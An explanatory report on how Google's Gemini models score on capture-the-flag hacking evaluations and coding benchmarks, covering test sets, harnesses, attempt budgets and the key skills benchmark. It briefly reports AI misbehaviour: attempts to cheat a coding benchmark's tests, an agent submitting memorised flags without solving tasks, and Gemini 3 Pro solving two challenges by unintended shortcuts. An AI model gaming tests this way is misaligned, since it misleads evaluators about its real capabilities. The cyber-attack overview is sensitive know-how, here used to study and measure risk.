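# Cyber evaluations and coding benchmark scores of Google's Gemini models

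## The tests, the models and the documents

Gemini is a family of AI models that Google has released since December 2023. Each is a large language model, a program that takes in text (in Gemini's case also images, audio and video) and writes text in reply, including computer code. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, has tested successive Gemini models on hacking exercises, mainly to measure how much they could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Google has also published the models' scores on standard sets of programming problems, called coding benchmarks, often in tables that include rival models' scores.

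Comparing these two series of scores may show whether hacking skill follows from coding skill. If it does, a jump in a coding score is an early sign of a jump in cyber capability, and people outside Google can see that sign on launch day. Otherwise, coding scores are a poor guide to the danger, and there is no substitute for the hacking tests.

One reason to expect a link between coding and cyber scores is that people who break into software have to work out how it behaves, often by reading its code, and then write small programs to test their ideas. But they have to find something the programmer overlooked, without the description of the desired result that comes with a programming task.

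Two of Google's own models provide slight evidence that cyber skill and general programming ability can change separately. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) describes a version of the general-purpose model Gemini 3.5 Flash that Google trained further on security work. Google ran both versions a fixed number of times on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The security version found 55 distinct confirmed issues and the ordinary one found 47. Both come from the same model, so the extra training presumably caused the difference. But the difference is small and was measured on only one piece of software, and without coding scores for both versions, we can't tell whether general programming ability changed as well.

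### Capture-the-flag challenges

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a hacking exercise that a player solves by finding a hidden string of characters, the flag. Security students and professionals have long used these challenges for practice and competitions, and AI laboratories have adopted them to test models.

Suppose an instructor builds a website for an imaginary town library and puts it on a practice computer with no internet connection. The site has a staff-only page containing the text "flag{quiet-heron-41}", and the instructor has deliberately left a mistake in the part of the site that controls who can open each page. A player gets the site's address and a one-sentence instruction to read the staff page. If they find the mistake, they can open the page, copy the flag and submit it.

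A program marks this by comparing the string with the right answer. Nobody is likely to guess "quiet-heron-41", so a player who has it almost certainly got in by some route. The result is all or nothing, though. A player who spots the mistake but runs out of time scores zero, the same as one who never understood the site.

Challenges vary widely in difficulty. The library's mistake might be visible on the front page, or the player might need to combine three mistakes that are each useless alone. Google sorts many of its challenges into easy, medium and hard, so a count of solved challenges means little without their difficulty levels. Its later tests also include end-to-end attack challenges, which are simulated attacks in which the model has to complete several stages in order.

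Even a hard CTF challenge is easier than a real target in one respect, because the player knows that someone deliberately left a way in.

### How a model plays

A language model cannot open a website on its own, since all it does is produce text. For that it needs an agent harness, the software around a model that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. In the library challenge an attempt would go roughly like this:

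1. The harness starts a fresh copy of the library site and sends the model the instructions, with a list of the tools it may use, such as a command line.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then one command, say a request for the front page.
3. The harness picks the command out of the text, runs it on the practice computer and sends the output back to the model.
4. The model reads the output and writes another command. Most of an attempt consists of going round this loop, with plenty of dead ends.
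5. The attempt ends when the model hands in the right flag, or when it reaches a limit that the testers have set on time, commands or text.

For a second attempt the harness starts the site afresh and the model begins again with no memory of the first.

A cyber score measures a model and its harness together. Google's Flash Cyber model, for example, runs inside CodeMender, a Google agent that finds and repairs security flaws. For CyberGym, a benchmark built from hundreds of real software vulnerabilities, Popa and Flynn configured CodeMender to call the model up to five times and merge the findings into one report. If CodeMender called the model only once, the score might well be lower.

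Safeguards can also lower a model's score. Companies train their public models to refuse some hacking requests, and a model that refuses a challenge scores zero however skilled it is. When Popa and Flynn compared models on unpublished flaws in Chrome, they left out versions of Anthropic's Claude later than Opus 4.6 because those versions refused the tasks. Google runs some of its cyber tests with the safeguards switched off to avoid such refusals.

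### Coding benchmarks

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks whose answers are marked automatically, usually by running tests that the model's code has to pass. In HumanEval, one of the older benchmarks, each problem describes a small function in words, and the model has to write it in Python. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the first generation of models, gives a HumanEval score of 74.4% for Gemini Ultra, the largest of them. That is 122 of the 164 problems.

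Such problems circulate on the web, so a model may have seen the answers in training. Benchmark builders have tried to avoid this by using new problems. LiveCodeBench, for example, keeps adding them, and Google's 2025 scores on it cover only problems from January to May of that year. Google also wrote a private set called Natural2Code from material that was not on the web.

Newer benchmarks require much more than writing one function. The model may have to repair a fault somewhere in a large existing program or complete a job at the command line. It needs a harness for this, as it does for hacking. Automatic marking can also go wrong here, since code can sometimes pass the tests without doing the job. Google now measures this kind of cheating. It reported a successful cheating rate of 0% for Gemini 4 Carbon, one of its newest models, on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, with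 attempts at cheating in 0.4% of cases (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors*).

Cyber evaluations and coding benchmarks usually count success differently. Google counts a cyber challenge as solved if the model finds the flag on any try within its attempt budget, which is the number of separate tries it gets at one challenge. Coding benchmarks usually report a single-attempt score, also written pass@1, which is the share of tasks that a model completes on one try.

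The division has exceptions. In the same announcement as the five-call CyberGym result, Popa and Flynn gave pass@1 figures for two other security tests, one on Chrome and one that Google's Big Sleep team built from hard-to-find vulnerabilities. It therefore helps to check the counting rule before interpreting any Gemini score.

### The releases

The number in a Gemini model's name is its generation, and the word after it indicates roughly what kind of model it is. Pro models are large and general-purpose, and Flash models are faster and cheaper. Deep Think is a mode in which a model pursues several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering. Flash Cyber models are Flash models with the extra security training described above. Google switched to the names of chemical elements with the fourth generation.

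The word "release" has become less precise over the same period. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the first users were vetted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program, who received it without guardrails. Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that paying customers got Argon around the middle of October, two weeks before Gemini 4 Carbon appeared.

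Google released Carbon in the same way, first to a group of defenders on 28 October and then to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). It then released Hydrogen, a fast, cheaper model for routine agent work, on 12 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*) and Neon, a lower-cost model for complex coding and analysis, on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*).

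### Where Google reports the cyber results

Google has moved its cyber results from one kind of document to another several times. In the early generations the main document was the technical report, a long academic-style paper on a model's performance. The report on Gemini 1.0 gave coding scores, but the hacking results came out separately, in a March 2024 research paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The technical report on Gemini 1.5 contained both. The cyber results for Gemini 2.0 are again in a research paper, published in 2025 by Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues. Google DeepMind's current cyber test, the key skills benchmark, builds on that paper. The next document, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is a technical report dated 17 June 2025, about three months after the first public version of 2.5 Pro.

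A model card is shorter and summarises a model's intended use, limitations and safety results. Google may revise a card after publication, so the dates in *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of them, are dates of publication or of the latest update. The index lists 27 June 2025 for 2.5 Pro, long after people had started using the model.

For some models, the model card also includes the cyber results. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) gives a LiveCodeBench score and, a few pages later, the number of hacking challenges solved at each level of difficulty. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is much less useful for comparison because it describes an increase in cyber capabilities over Gemini 3 Pro only in words, with no count of challenges solved.

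Two longer kinds of safety report have appeared since late 2025. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the tests and the reasoning behind the conclusion in each area of risk, including cybersecurity. The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's set of rules for testing its strongest models for severe risks and responding to the results.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is a later report of the same kind and covers more ground. Its cybersecurity chapter, which begins on page 33, has sections on testing by outside organisations and on elicitation, the work testers do to get a model's best performance. Other chapters cover the safeguards against misuse and how well they withstand attack. Google published a shorter post on the same subject, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on 13 October.

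| Model | First release or announcement | Where to look for cyber results |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | Research paper, March 2024 |
| Gemini 1.5 | February 2024 | Technical report |
| Gemini 2.0 | December 2024 | Research paper, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Technical report, June 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | Model card |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework report |
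| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Model card |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Model card |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | Model card |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 21 July 2026 | Launch announcement |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | Model card |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | Model card |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | 2 September 2026 | Launch announcement |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | Safety and security report |
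| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | Launch announcement |

Google DeepMind's index, whose newest entry dates from 5 November 2026, has no model card for Carbon or for either Flash Cyber model, although Google promotes these models most heavily for security work. The figures in their launch announcements come from benchmarks that other organisations built or from internal product tests.

Google launched its second Flash Cyber model in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (Doshi and Popa, 2026). The model scored 86.2% on CyberGym and 47.2% on CWE-Bench, a test of repairing flaws, according to *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (Plumb, 2026). For Carbon, Pogorelec listed 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software, and 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether it can tell if an attacker could use them. Google ran both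 tests without guardrails. Neither percentage can be converted into a number of key skills challenges solved, so Carbon's results cannot be added directly to Google's series for its earlier models.

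## Three early sets of hacking challenges, from Gemini 1.0 to 2.5

Google tested its Gemini models, from 1.0 to 2.5, on three sets of capture-the-flag challenges. Researchers at Princeton University created the easy set, InterCode-CTF. Google wrote the medium set itself and based the hard one on Hack The Box, a commercial website where people practise breaking into computers. Phuong and colleagues described the tests in their March 2024 paper, and Google kept using them, with small changes, for the next year and a half.

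Google defines easy challenges as college-student level, medium as graduate-student level and hard as the level of an experienced cybersecurity professional. These labels are rough. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) puts InterCode-CTF at high-school level, while *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) puts the benchmark's hardest tasks at the level of a junior professional.

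### InterCode-CTF

Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) built *InterCode* to test how well models write ordinary code when a harness lets them learn from the results, as human programmers do. To show that the same software could handle harder problems, they also created InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice site connected with Carnegie Mellon University.

Each task consists of an instruction, some files and a hidden flag. The harness copies the files into a container, a sealed-off environment that behaves like a separate computer, where the model runs commands. The container protects the testers' machines, since one mistaken command can delete everything on a disk.

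*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reproduces one of the cryptography tasks. The model receives a short program that encrypts text, a file containing a public key, and an instruction to break RSA three times. RSA is a widely used encryption method that is secure only if its user chooses the numbers well. The model has to read the program, find the weakness in how it uses RSA, and write code that recovers the flag.

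In a task like this, everything the model needs is in one folder. It doesn't have to find a target or get past a login page, and it can check its ideas immediately. Most of InterCode-CTF resembles this example more than it resembles a break-in, as the breakdown by Turtayev and colleagues makes clear:

| Category | What the solver does | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| General skills | Uses the command line and simple scripts | 33 |
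| Reverse engineering | Works out what an unfamiliar program does | 27 |
| Cryptography | Recovers a message from weak encryption | 19 |
| Forensics | Finds information concealed in files | 15 |
| Binary exploitation | Makes a flawed program do something its author did not intend | 4 |
| Web exploitation | Does the same to a website | 2 |

Only six in 100 InterCode-CTF tasks involve exploiting a flaw in a program or website. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can use a command line and solve technical puzzles, but much weaker evidence that it can attack a computer.

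The tasks were still difficult for the models of 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100, including 20 in general skills but only 7 in reverse engineering and 4 in cryptography. According to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), GPT-4 had trouble with challenges that needed several steps of investigation.

### The in-house set and Hack The Box

Google's in-house set has 13 challenges. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) describes hacking tests in which a model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret. That description fits the in-house set better than InterCode-CTF, where the model often just studies files.

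*Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (Heckel, 2024) summarises the skills that Phuong and colleagues tested. They include basic attacks on websites, the use of off-the-shelf exploits (ready-made code for attacking a known flaw), password cracking, and password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts). For most of these, a solver needs to learn something about the target before choosing an attack. For example, an exploit for the wrong version of a program fails, and the error message may not explain why.

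Google has since made the in-house challenges public. Outsiders can now repeat the test with Inspect, a testing framework from the British government's AI institute, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). But companies may also accidentally train later models on the challenges.

The hard set also has 13 challenges. Hack The Box offers virtual machines, or "boxes", that users try to take over. A player normally starts with little more than the machine's network address. They have to find out which services are running, then find a weak one and use it to get in. They often need a second weakness to gain full control. InterCode-CTF tasks rarely require anything like this, because the files in the folder already narrow the search. On a full machine, a player can spend hours on a service with no weakness.

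Hack The Box machines vary widely in difficulty, though. Heckel chose older ones that the site rates as easy, and found that the best downloadable models of mid-2024 matched a leading proprietary model at simple attacks on known flaws. By contrast, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on a coding model called CWM, describes a test in which four models failed to take over any of 10 machines, despite having ten attempts at each and being told what types of vulnerability were present. So the use of Hack The Box machines doesn't establish how hard a test is, and outside results on other machines don't show how a model would do on Google's 13.

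### The scores

The table shows how many challenges each model solved at least once. The figures for Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 come from the Gemma Team, which published them for comparison with Google's smaller, downloadable Gemma models. The figures for 2.5 Pro come from the preview model card and the June 2025 technical report.

| Model | InterCode-CTF (easy) | In-house set (medium) | Hack The Box (hard) | Attempts per challenge |
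|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 28/76 | 3/13 | 0/13 | Not given with the scores |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62/76 | 4/13 | 0/13 | Not given with the scores |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 version | 75/76 | 10/13 | 1/13 | Not given with the scores |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 report | 74/76 | 11/13 | 1/13 | 5 to 30, depending on complexity |

Google also tested Gemini 2.0 models and charted their results. It described the change from 2.0 to 2.5 as small on both InterCode-CTF and the in-house set, so most of the in-house improvement over 1.5 Pro must have come with Gemini 2.0.

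Progress appeared on different sets at different times. Between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.5 Pro, the number of InterCode-CTF challenges solved more than doubled, while the number of in-house challenges solved rose by one. The in-house count then rose from 4 to 11, by which time the models were solving almost all of the InterCode-CTF challenges. The Hack The Box count hardly changed throughout. Any one set alone would have shown little or no progress for at least part of this period, though the models were improving throughout.

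Of the two rows for 2.5 Pro, the later one shows one fewer challenge solved on InterCode-CTF and one more on the in-house set. The in-house set has only 13 challenges, so solving one more raises the score by nearly 8 percentage points, but that gain could easily be luck rather than progress.

Luck matters more because one success is enough for a challenge to count as solved. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each try, it has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 5 tries and a 79% chance in 30. Google gave the range of 5 to 30 tries for these three sets in the chart's caption. The accompanying text gives 10 to 50, but that range also covers the key skills benchmark. Without the exact number for each challenge, we can't tell whether 2.5 Pro solved its one Hack The Box challenge reliably or only once in many tries.

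### Why the number of InterCode-CTF tasks changed

Yang and colleagues published 100 tasks. Google used 81 of them for its first results and 76 for its later ones. According to a footnote in the preview model card, Google removed five of the 81 because they need internet access, which it does not allow during these tests for security reasons.

It is less clear which tasks Google left out to reach 81. Turtayev and colleagues removed 15 tasks from their own version. Twelve depended on unavailable internet resources, two required the model to look at images, and one had a flag that no longer matched the website it came from. They reported that Google excluded the same 15 and seven more. But that would leave 78 tasks, so their list can't be quite right for either of Google's totals. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* excluded only 10 tasks as faulty. An InterCode-CTF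 percentage can therefore be out of 100, 90, 85, 81 or 76 tasks.

The drop in the number of tasks can't fully explain the rise in Gemini 1.0's score. According to Turtayev and colleagues, Phuong and colleagues originally reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks, or 30%. The Gemma Team later gave 28 of 76, or 37%, for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If the model had failed all five of the removed tasks, its score would have risen only to 24 of 76, or 32%. Something else must also have changed, such as the harness, the number of attempts or the exact version of the model.

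Google's figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro also changed, rising significantly between the Gemini 1.5 technical report and the preview model card. Google thought the likely reasons were improvements to the model's later training and to the harness. Results labelled "Gemini 1.5 Pro" therefore reflect more than one level of hacking ability, even on the same challenges.

### Where the early models failed

For Gemini 1.0, Google tested the Pro and Ultra models that developers could use and Gemini Advanced, a consumer version, giving each access to a command line. Ultra and Advanced could solve various entry-level challenges, but all the models struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning.

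Yang and colleagues had seen similar problems in other models a few months earlier, on ordinary programming tasks. They tested each model both with a single attempt and with up to ten turns in which it could see the result of each command. On database queries, GPT-4's success rate rose from 9.1% to 73.7% with extra turns. The rate for text-bison, a version of Google's earlier model PaLM 2, rose only from 11.5% to 12.9%.

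The records of these attempts showed that, in later turns, models repeated commands they had already tried, made poor use of recent output, or continued with an approach that was clearly failing. Yang and colleagues suggested that the models lost track of what was relevant as the history grew longer.

According to Turtayev and colleagues, Phuong and colleagues found that in the hacking tests a model often knew the right next action but did not rank it first. This weakness matters more in longer challenges. A model that picks a useful command 80% of the time and can't recover from a bad one will get through three steps about half the time, but through ten steps only about one time in nine. Real models can sometimes recover, so this calculation is too pessimistic, but it shows how a model could do reasonably well on InterCode-CTF and still score zero on Hack The Box without lacking any particular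 hacking knowledge.

It also explains why extra attempts help. If the right command is the model's second choice, it will sometimes come up on another try.

### What changed by Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nearly all of the easy set and most of the medium set. Several changes since Gemini 1.5 are probably relevant to the earlier weakness in planning.

The most obvious is that 2.5 Pro reasons at length before it responds, which Google calls thinking. Earlier Gemini models produced an answer immediately. Google trained the newer ones by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds, to use extra computation for reasoning. The training also included environments where the model had to take several actions in a row and use tools. In addition, the maximum length of a reply went up from about 8,000 tokens to about 64,000. (A token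 is a word or part of a word.)

The harness for 2.5 Pro was fairly simple. It let the model run shell commands and Python scripts, and prompted it to think about its plans and adjust them. The prompting addresses one of the failures in the early records, where models kept following plans that were not working.

Google did not run an experiment to separate these causes. Testing 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro in the same harness, with thinking turned on and off, would have roughly shown how much each contributed. The rise from 4 to 11 on the in-house set is probably too large to be luck, but we don't know how much of it came from the model.

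The improvement did not carry over to the hard set, where 2.5 Pro solved one of 13 challenges. Better planning was evidently enough for a small simulated target but usually not for these challenges. In the preview model card, Google wrote that the model still struggled with the hardest challenges, which Google considered representative of the difficulty of real attacks.

### Tests of spotting vulnerable code

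Hacking challenges test whether a model can exploit a weakness. In the early generations, Google also tested whether models could recognise one by reading code. In one kind of task, the model had to decide whether a function, a self-contained piece of a program, was vulnerable. In the other, it had to decide whether a programmer's change to the code fixed a security problem. An attacker could use this second skill to find flaws in computers whose owners have not yet installed the fix.

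Gemini 1.0's accuracy was notably low on both tasks, according to Google's report on that generation. The Gemma Team later published figures for several public collections of examples:

| Test | Task | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseVul | Vulnerable functions | 54% | 58% |
| PrimeVul | Vulnerable functions | Not given | 60% |
| PrimeVul Paired | Vulnerable functions, in matched pairs | Not given | 51% |
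| SPI | Security fixes | 59% | 56% |
| SecretPatch | Security fixes | 74% | 67% |

These were multiple-choice questions, so a model could get many right by guessing. The Gemma Team described performance on PrimeVul, DiverseVul and SPI as close to chance. SecretPatch was the exception, but Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse on it than the older model, and slightly worse on SPI.

Over the same period, the InterCode-CTF count rose from 28 to 62. If both tests measured the same hacking ability, the accuracy figures should have risen noticeably too. One likely reason they didn't is that the model couldn't run anything in the reading tests. In a capture-the-flag challenge, it can try an idea and see what happens, and 1.5 Pro was presumably better at that than its predecessor. Whether a function is vulnerable can also depend on code elsewhere in the program, which would limit how well anyone could do from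 the function alone.

The cybersecurity results for Gemini 2.5 Pro cover only capture-the-flag challenges, so this series ends with Gemini 1.5.

### Why Google retired the three sets

By June 2025, Google had concluded that the three sets showed little about how Gemini 2.5 compared with earlier generations. InterCode-CTF and the in-house set had become too easy, and Hack The Box was still too difficult. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google said it had retired all three because they added little to what it learned from the key skills benchmark.

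InterCode-CTF was saturated by then, but a saturated test can still show whether the testing equipment works. If a new model that should solve almost every task solved only half, the testers would suspect a broken tool or a model that was refusing to take part. A saturated test can also distinguish between weaker models. CodeGemma 7B, a small Google coding model, solved 12 of the 76 tasks, and the larger Gemma 2 27B solved 34. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* still used the set in 2026 to test models small enough to run on an organisation's own computers.

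Very high scores on an old public test may mean that a model has seen the answers. Turtayev and colleagues noticed that one of their agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, sometimes submitted flags from other tasks when it was stuck. They then asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven took only a turn or two, which might mean that those tasks were easy to guess. They concluded that the training data probably contained part of the set. They used only OpenAI models, so this is not direct evidence about Gemini, but the tasks were just as available to Google.

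A captured flag doesn't show how the model found it, which *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* raises as a general problem with such tests. For the March 2025 version of 2.5 Pro, Google staff read at least one successful attempt from each set that had one, and used AI to look for obvious cheating. They found none, but a sample as small as one attempt per set would be unlikely to reveal a handful of memorised answers among 75.

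Google argued that poor performance on the hard set ruled out the ability to automate a whole attack. It did not think this ruled out the ability to speed up human attackers, who might need help with parts of an attack that the challenges did not cover. Even the argument about automation depends on testers getting the model to perform as well as it can. Gemini 1.0's score of 24 out of 81 on InterCode-CTF seemed to show limited ability, but within nine months Turtayev and colleagues had reached 95% on 85 tasks with OpenAI models and a better agent.

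A score of zero can also hide progress. Neither Gemini 1.0 Ultra nor 1.5 Pro solved any of the Hack The Box challenges. The Gemma Team's report includes another test, of whether a model could copy itself to other machines and obtain resources, in which neither model completed any of the 10 challenges. Google also counted intermediate milestones in that test, and Ultra reached 16 of 45 while 1.5 Pro reached 25. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* counted steps on Hack The Box itself and found that models that took over no machines still completed 41% to 54% of the steps on average.

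Google could have counted steps in its own hard set too. This would have taken extra work, because someone has to decide what the steps are and a model may find a route that skips them. But step counts could have shown something closer to a trend across the three generations than scores of zero and one did.

The case for retiring the two easier sets is strong because 2.5 Pro left only two tasks unsolved on each. It is weaker for Hack The Box, where 12 of the 13 challenges remained unsolved. If Gemini 3 Pro had solved five or six of them, it would have shown a clear increase on a set that Google had used since Gemini 1.0. The key skills benchmark replaced Hack The Box, but the scores that Google published with 2.5 Pro include no results on it for Gemini 1.0 or 1.5.

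## The key skills benchmark and simulated attacks, from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 4

Google wants to estimate how much time or money a model would save a real attacker. Scores on the three older sets show whether a model can hack something, but this saving is much harder to estimate from them. Google DeepMind created the key skills benchmark to test the abilities that affect the saving.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez et al., 2025) describes the method behind the benchmark. Rodriguez and colleagues started from real attacks, estimated which parts take the most resources, and looked for challenges that test whether AI can carry out those parts.

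### From real attacks to challenges

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, had records of more than 12,000 real cases of people using or trying to use AI in cyberattacks. Rodriguez and colleagues used these records to choose seven representative kinds of attack:

- Phishing, which tricks people into giving away access
- Malware, or malicious software
- Denial of service, which overloads a website or network until it stops working
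- Man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communication between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- Cross-site scripting, which puts malicious code into a web page that other people visit
- Zero-day attacks, which use a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about

Rodriguez and colleagues then split attacks into the seven phases of the cyber kill chain, which the defence company Lockheed Martin developed. An AI model that is useless in most phases could still greatly reduce the resources an attack takes if it helps with a phase that takes a lot of them. They call a phase a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the resources for the whole attack.

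The researchers drew up a first list of bottlenecks from detailed case reports by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. To check it, they asked ten offensive-security experts at Google to estimate the cost of repeating 13 very damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Each expert took two attacks and estimated, for every phase, the working days and direct expenses that a typical Google security expert would need without AI tools. A second expert reviewed or separately estimated each attack. The researchers converted the working days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year.

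| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks where it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the malicious software | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to break in | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 3% | 2 |
| Command and control | Communicates with the captured machines | 6% | 3 |
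| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 18% | 5 |

Breaking in accounts for about a tenth of the cost. Preparation is much more expensive. Weaponisation averaged about $207,000, or five months of one expert's time at the assumed salary.

Based on these shares, the average attack would still cost about 45% as much as before even if a model did all the reconnaissance and weaponisation for free. A much larger saving would require AI to help in most of the other phases too.

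These estimates are rough because they come from ten people at one company, and a single case can greatly change an average. Including SolarWinds, for example, raises the average cost of the last phase from $16,500 to $525,000. Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks, so it is probably the most expensive phase, but the order of the cheaper phases could easily be wrong.

The last step was to find challenges that test the bottlenecks. Rodriguez and colleagues took 50 from Pattern Labs, a company with a private library of capture-the-flag challenges. Because the library is private, models are much less likely to have seen its answers in training than those to InterCode-CTF. Some of the challenges require the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single service or machine. Others require it to work without setting off detection software, or to reach a broader goal in a simulated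 network.

### The four skills

In later documents, Google describes the benchmark in terms of four skills:

- **Reconnaissance** is finding information and applying it to a security problem.
- **Tool development** is designing and writing software specifically for cyber operations.
- **Tool usage** is using common and security-specific tools for routine steps in an attack.
- **Operational security** is staying hidden during and after an operation.

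Tool development is the closest of these skills to ordinary programming, and tool usage has a lot in common with the command-line work in newer coding benchmarks. Operational security has no obvious equivalent in coding benchmarks, because a programmer normally has no reason to hide what a program is doing from the computer's owner.

Rodriguez and colleagues emphasised evasion because most AI cyber tests had neglected it. The cost survey is not the main reason to include operational security, since installation and command and control, the phases where hiding matters most, together made up less than 10% of the average cost. But a phase-by-phase estimate may undervalue operational security, because an attacker discovered halfway through can lose everything spent up to that point.

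### Gemini 2.0 on version 1

Version 1 of the benchmark has 50 challenges. Two are at "strawman" level and only check whether the model can follow basic instructions. Eight easy ones involve common flaws in new settings, and 28 medium ones need several steps. The 12 hard ones require combining several insights and writing something non-trivial, and can be difficult even for experienced professionals.

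Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each challenge, they gave the model the attacker's goal, a description of the environment and instructions for its tools. It had 30 turns, with one shell command per turn. They counted a run as a success if the flag appeared anywhere in a command, its output or the model's own text, so the model did not have to identify the flag. They used both Google's harness and one from Pattern Labs to check that the results did not depend on the harness.

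The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It did best on operational security:

| Group of challenges | Success rate | Count that fits the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

The paper gives only the percentages, but the counts in the last column match them and add up to 11 of 50, so they are probably right. If so, the model solved one reconnaissance challenge, and solving one more would have doubled its reconnaissance score. The difference between reconnaissance and exploitation therefore means very little. The lead for operational security is more believable, though it also depends on a handful of challenges.

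Rodriguez and colleagues suggested that the operational security challenges were easier for Gemini 2.0 Flash because they depend less on long sequences of commands with perfect syntax. It often made simple mistakes, such as inventing an option that a command does not have, and in a long task one such mistake can make every later step fail. The model also relied on generic strategies and sometimes kept trying small variations of an idea that had already failed.

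The method's last step is to relate the scores to the phases to find where AI might save money. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model could be moderately effective at helping attackers keep their access without being noticed. But according to their survey, the phases where this would help most are the cheapest. The model's 30% on malware development may have been more important, because that skill belongs to the most expensive phase. Overall, they judged that the model could not give attackers a breakthrough.

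### Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on version 1

Google reported scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 and for Gemini 3 Pro that November. In June, it described the benchmark as having 48 challenges, the number left after removing the two at strawman level.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Attempts per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental | 4/8 | 4/28 | 1/12 | Not given with the scores |
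| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7/8 | 14/28 | 6/12 | 30 to 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 11/12 | 10 to 200, depending on model and difficulty |

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 27 of the 48 challenges, three times as many as the experimental 2.0 Flash. Part of the difference could be due to size, since Flash models are smaller than Pro models, and part to the number of attempts. But Google also tested Gemini 2.0 Pro and found that the 2.5 models did significantly better at every level of difficulty. Google left five challenges out of the 2.0 Pro results, however.

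2.5 Pro solved exactly half of the medium challenges and half of the hard ones. Experts had set the levels by how much skill a human attacker would need, which is evidently only a loose guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. For example, a task may be hard for people because it requires obscure knowledge, which a model may have learned in training.

The same model solved only one of the 13 Hack The Box challenges, which Google also rated as suitable for an experienced professional. This is probably because version 1 tests individual bottlenecks. One challenge might ask for an exploit for a known flaw, whereas the player on a Hack The Box machine has to find the flaw first. Testing bottlenecks made version 1 more informative in 2025, because models could succeed at some of it. But it also means that a model can score high on the hard challenges without being able to carry out an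 attack from start to finish.

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google focused on the 12 hard challenges, and the model solved 11. The harness let it run commands in Bash or PowerShell, write Python and search the web. Eight months after the paper that introduced it, version 1 was close to saturated, like the older sets.

### The two shortcuts

Gemini 3 Pro solved two of its 11 hard challenges in a way the designers had not intended. In the library exercise from the start of this report, a player might similarly find the flag in a backup file that the instructor forgot to delete. The player would have the right string but wouldn't have shown that they can get past the access controls.

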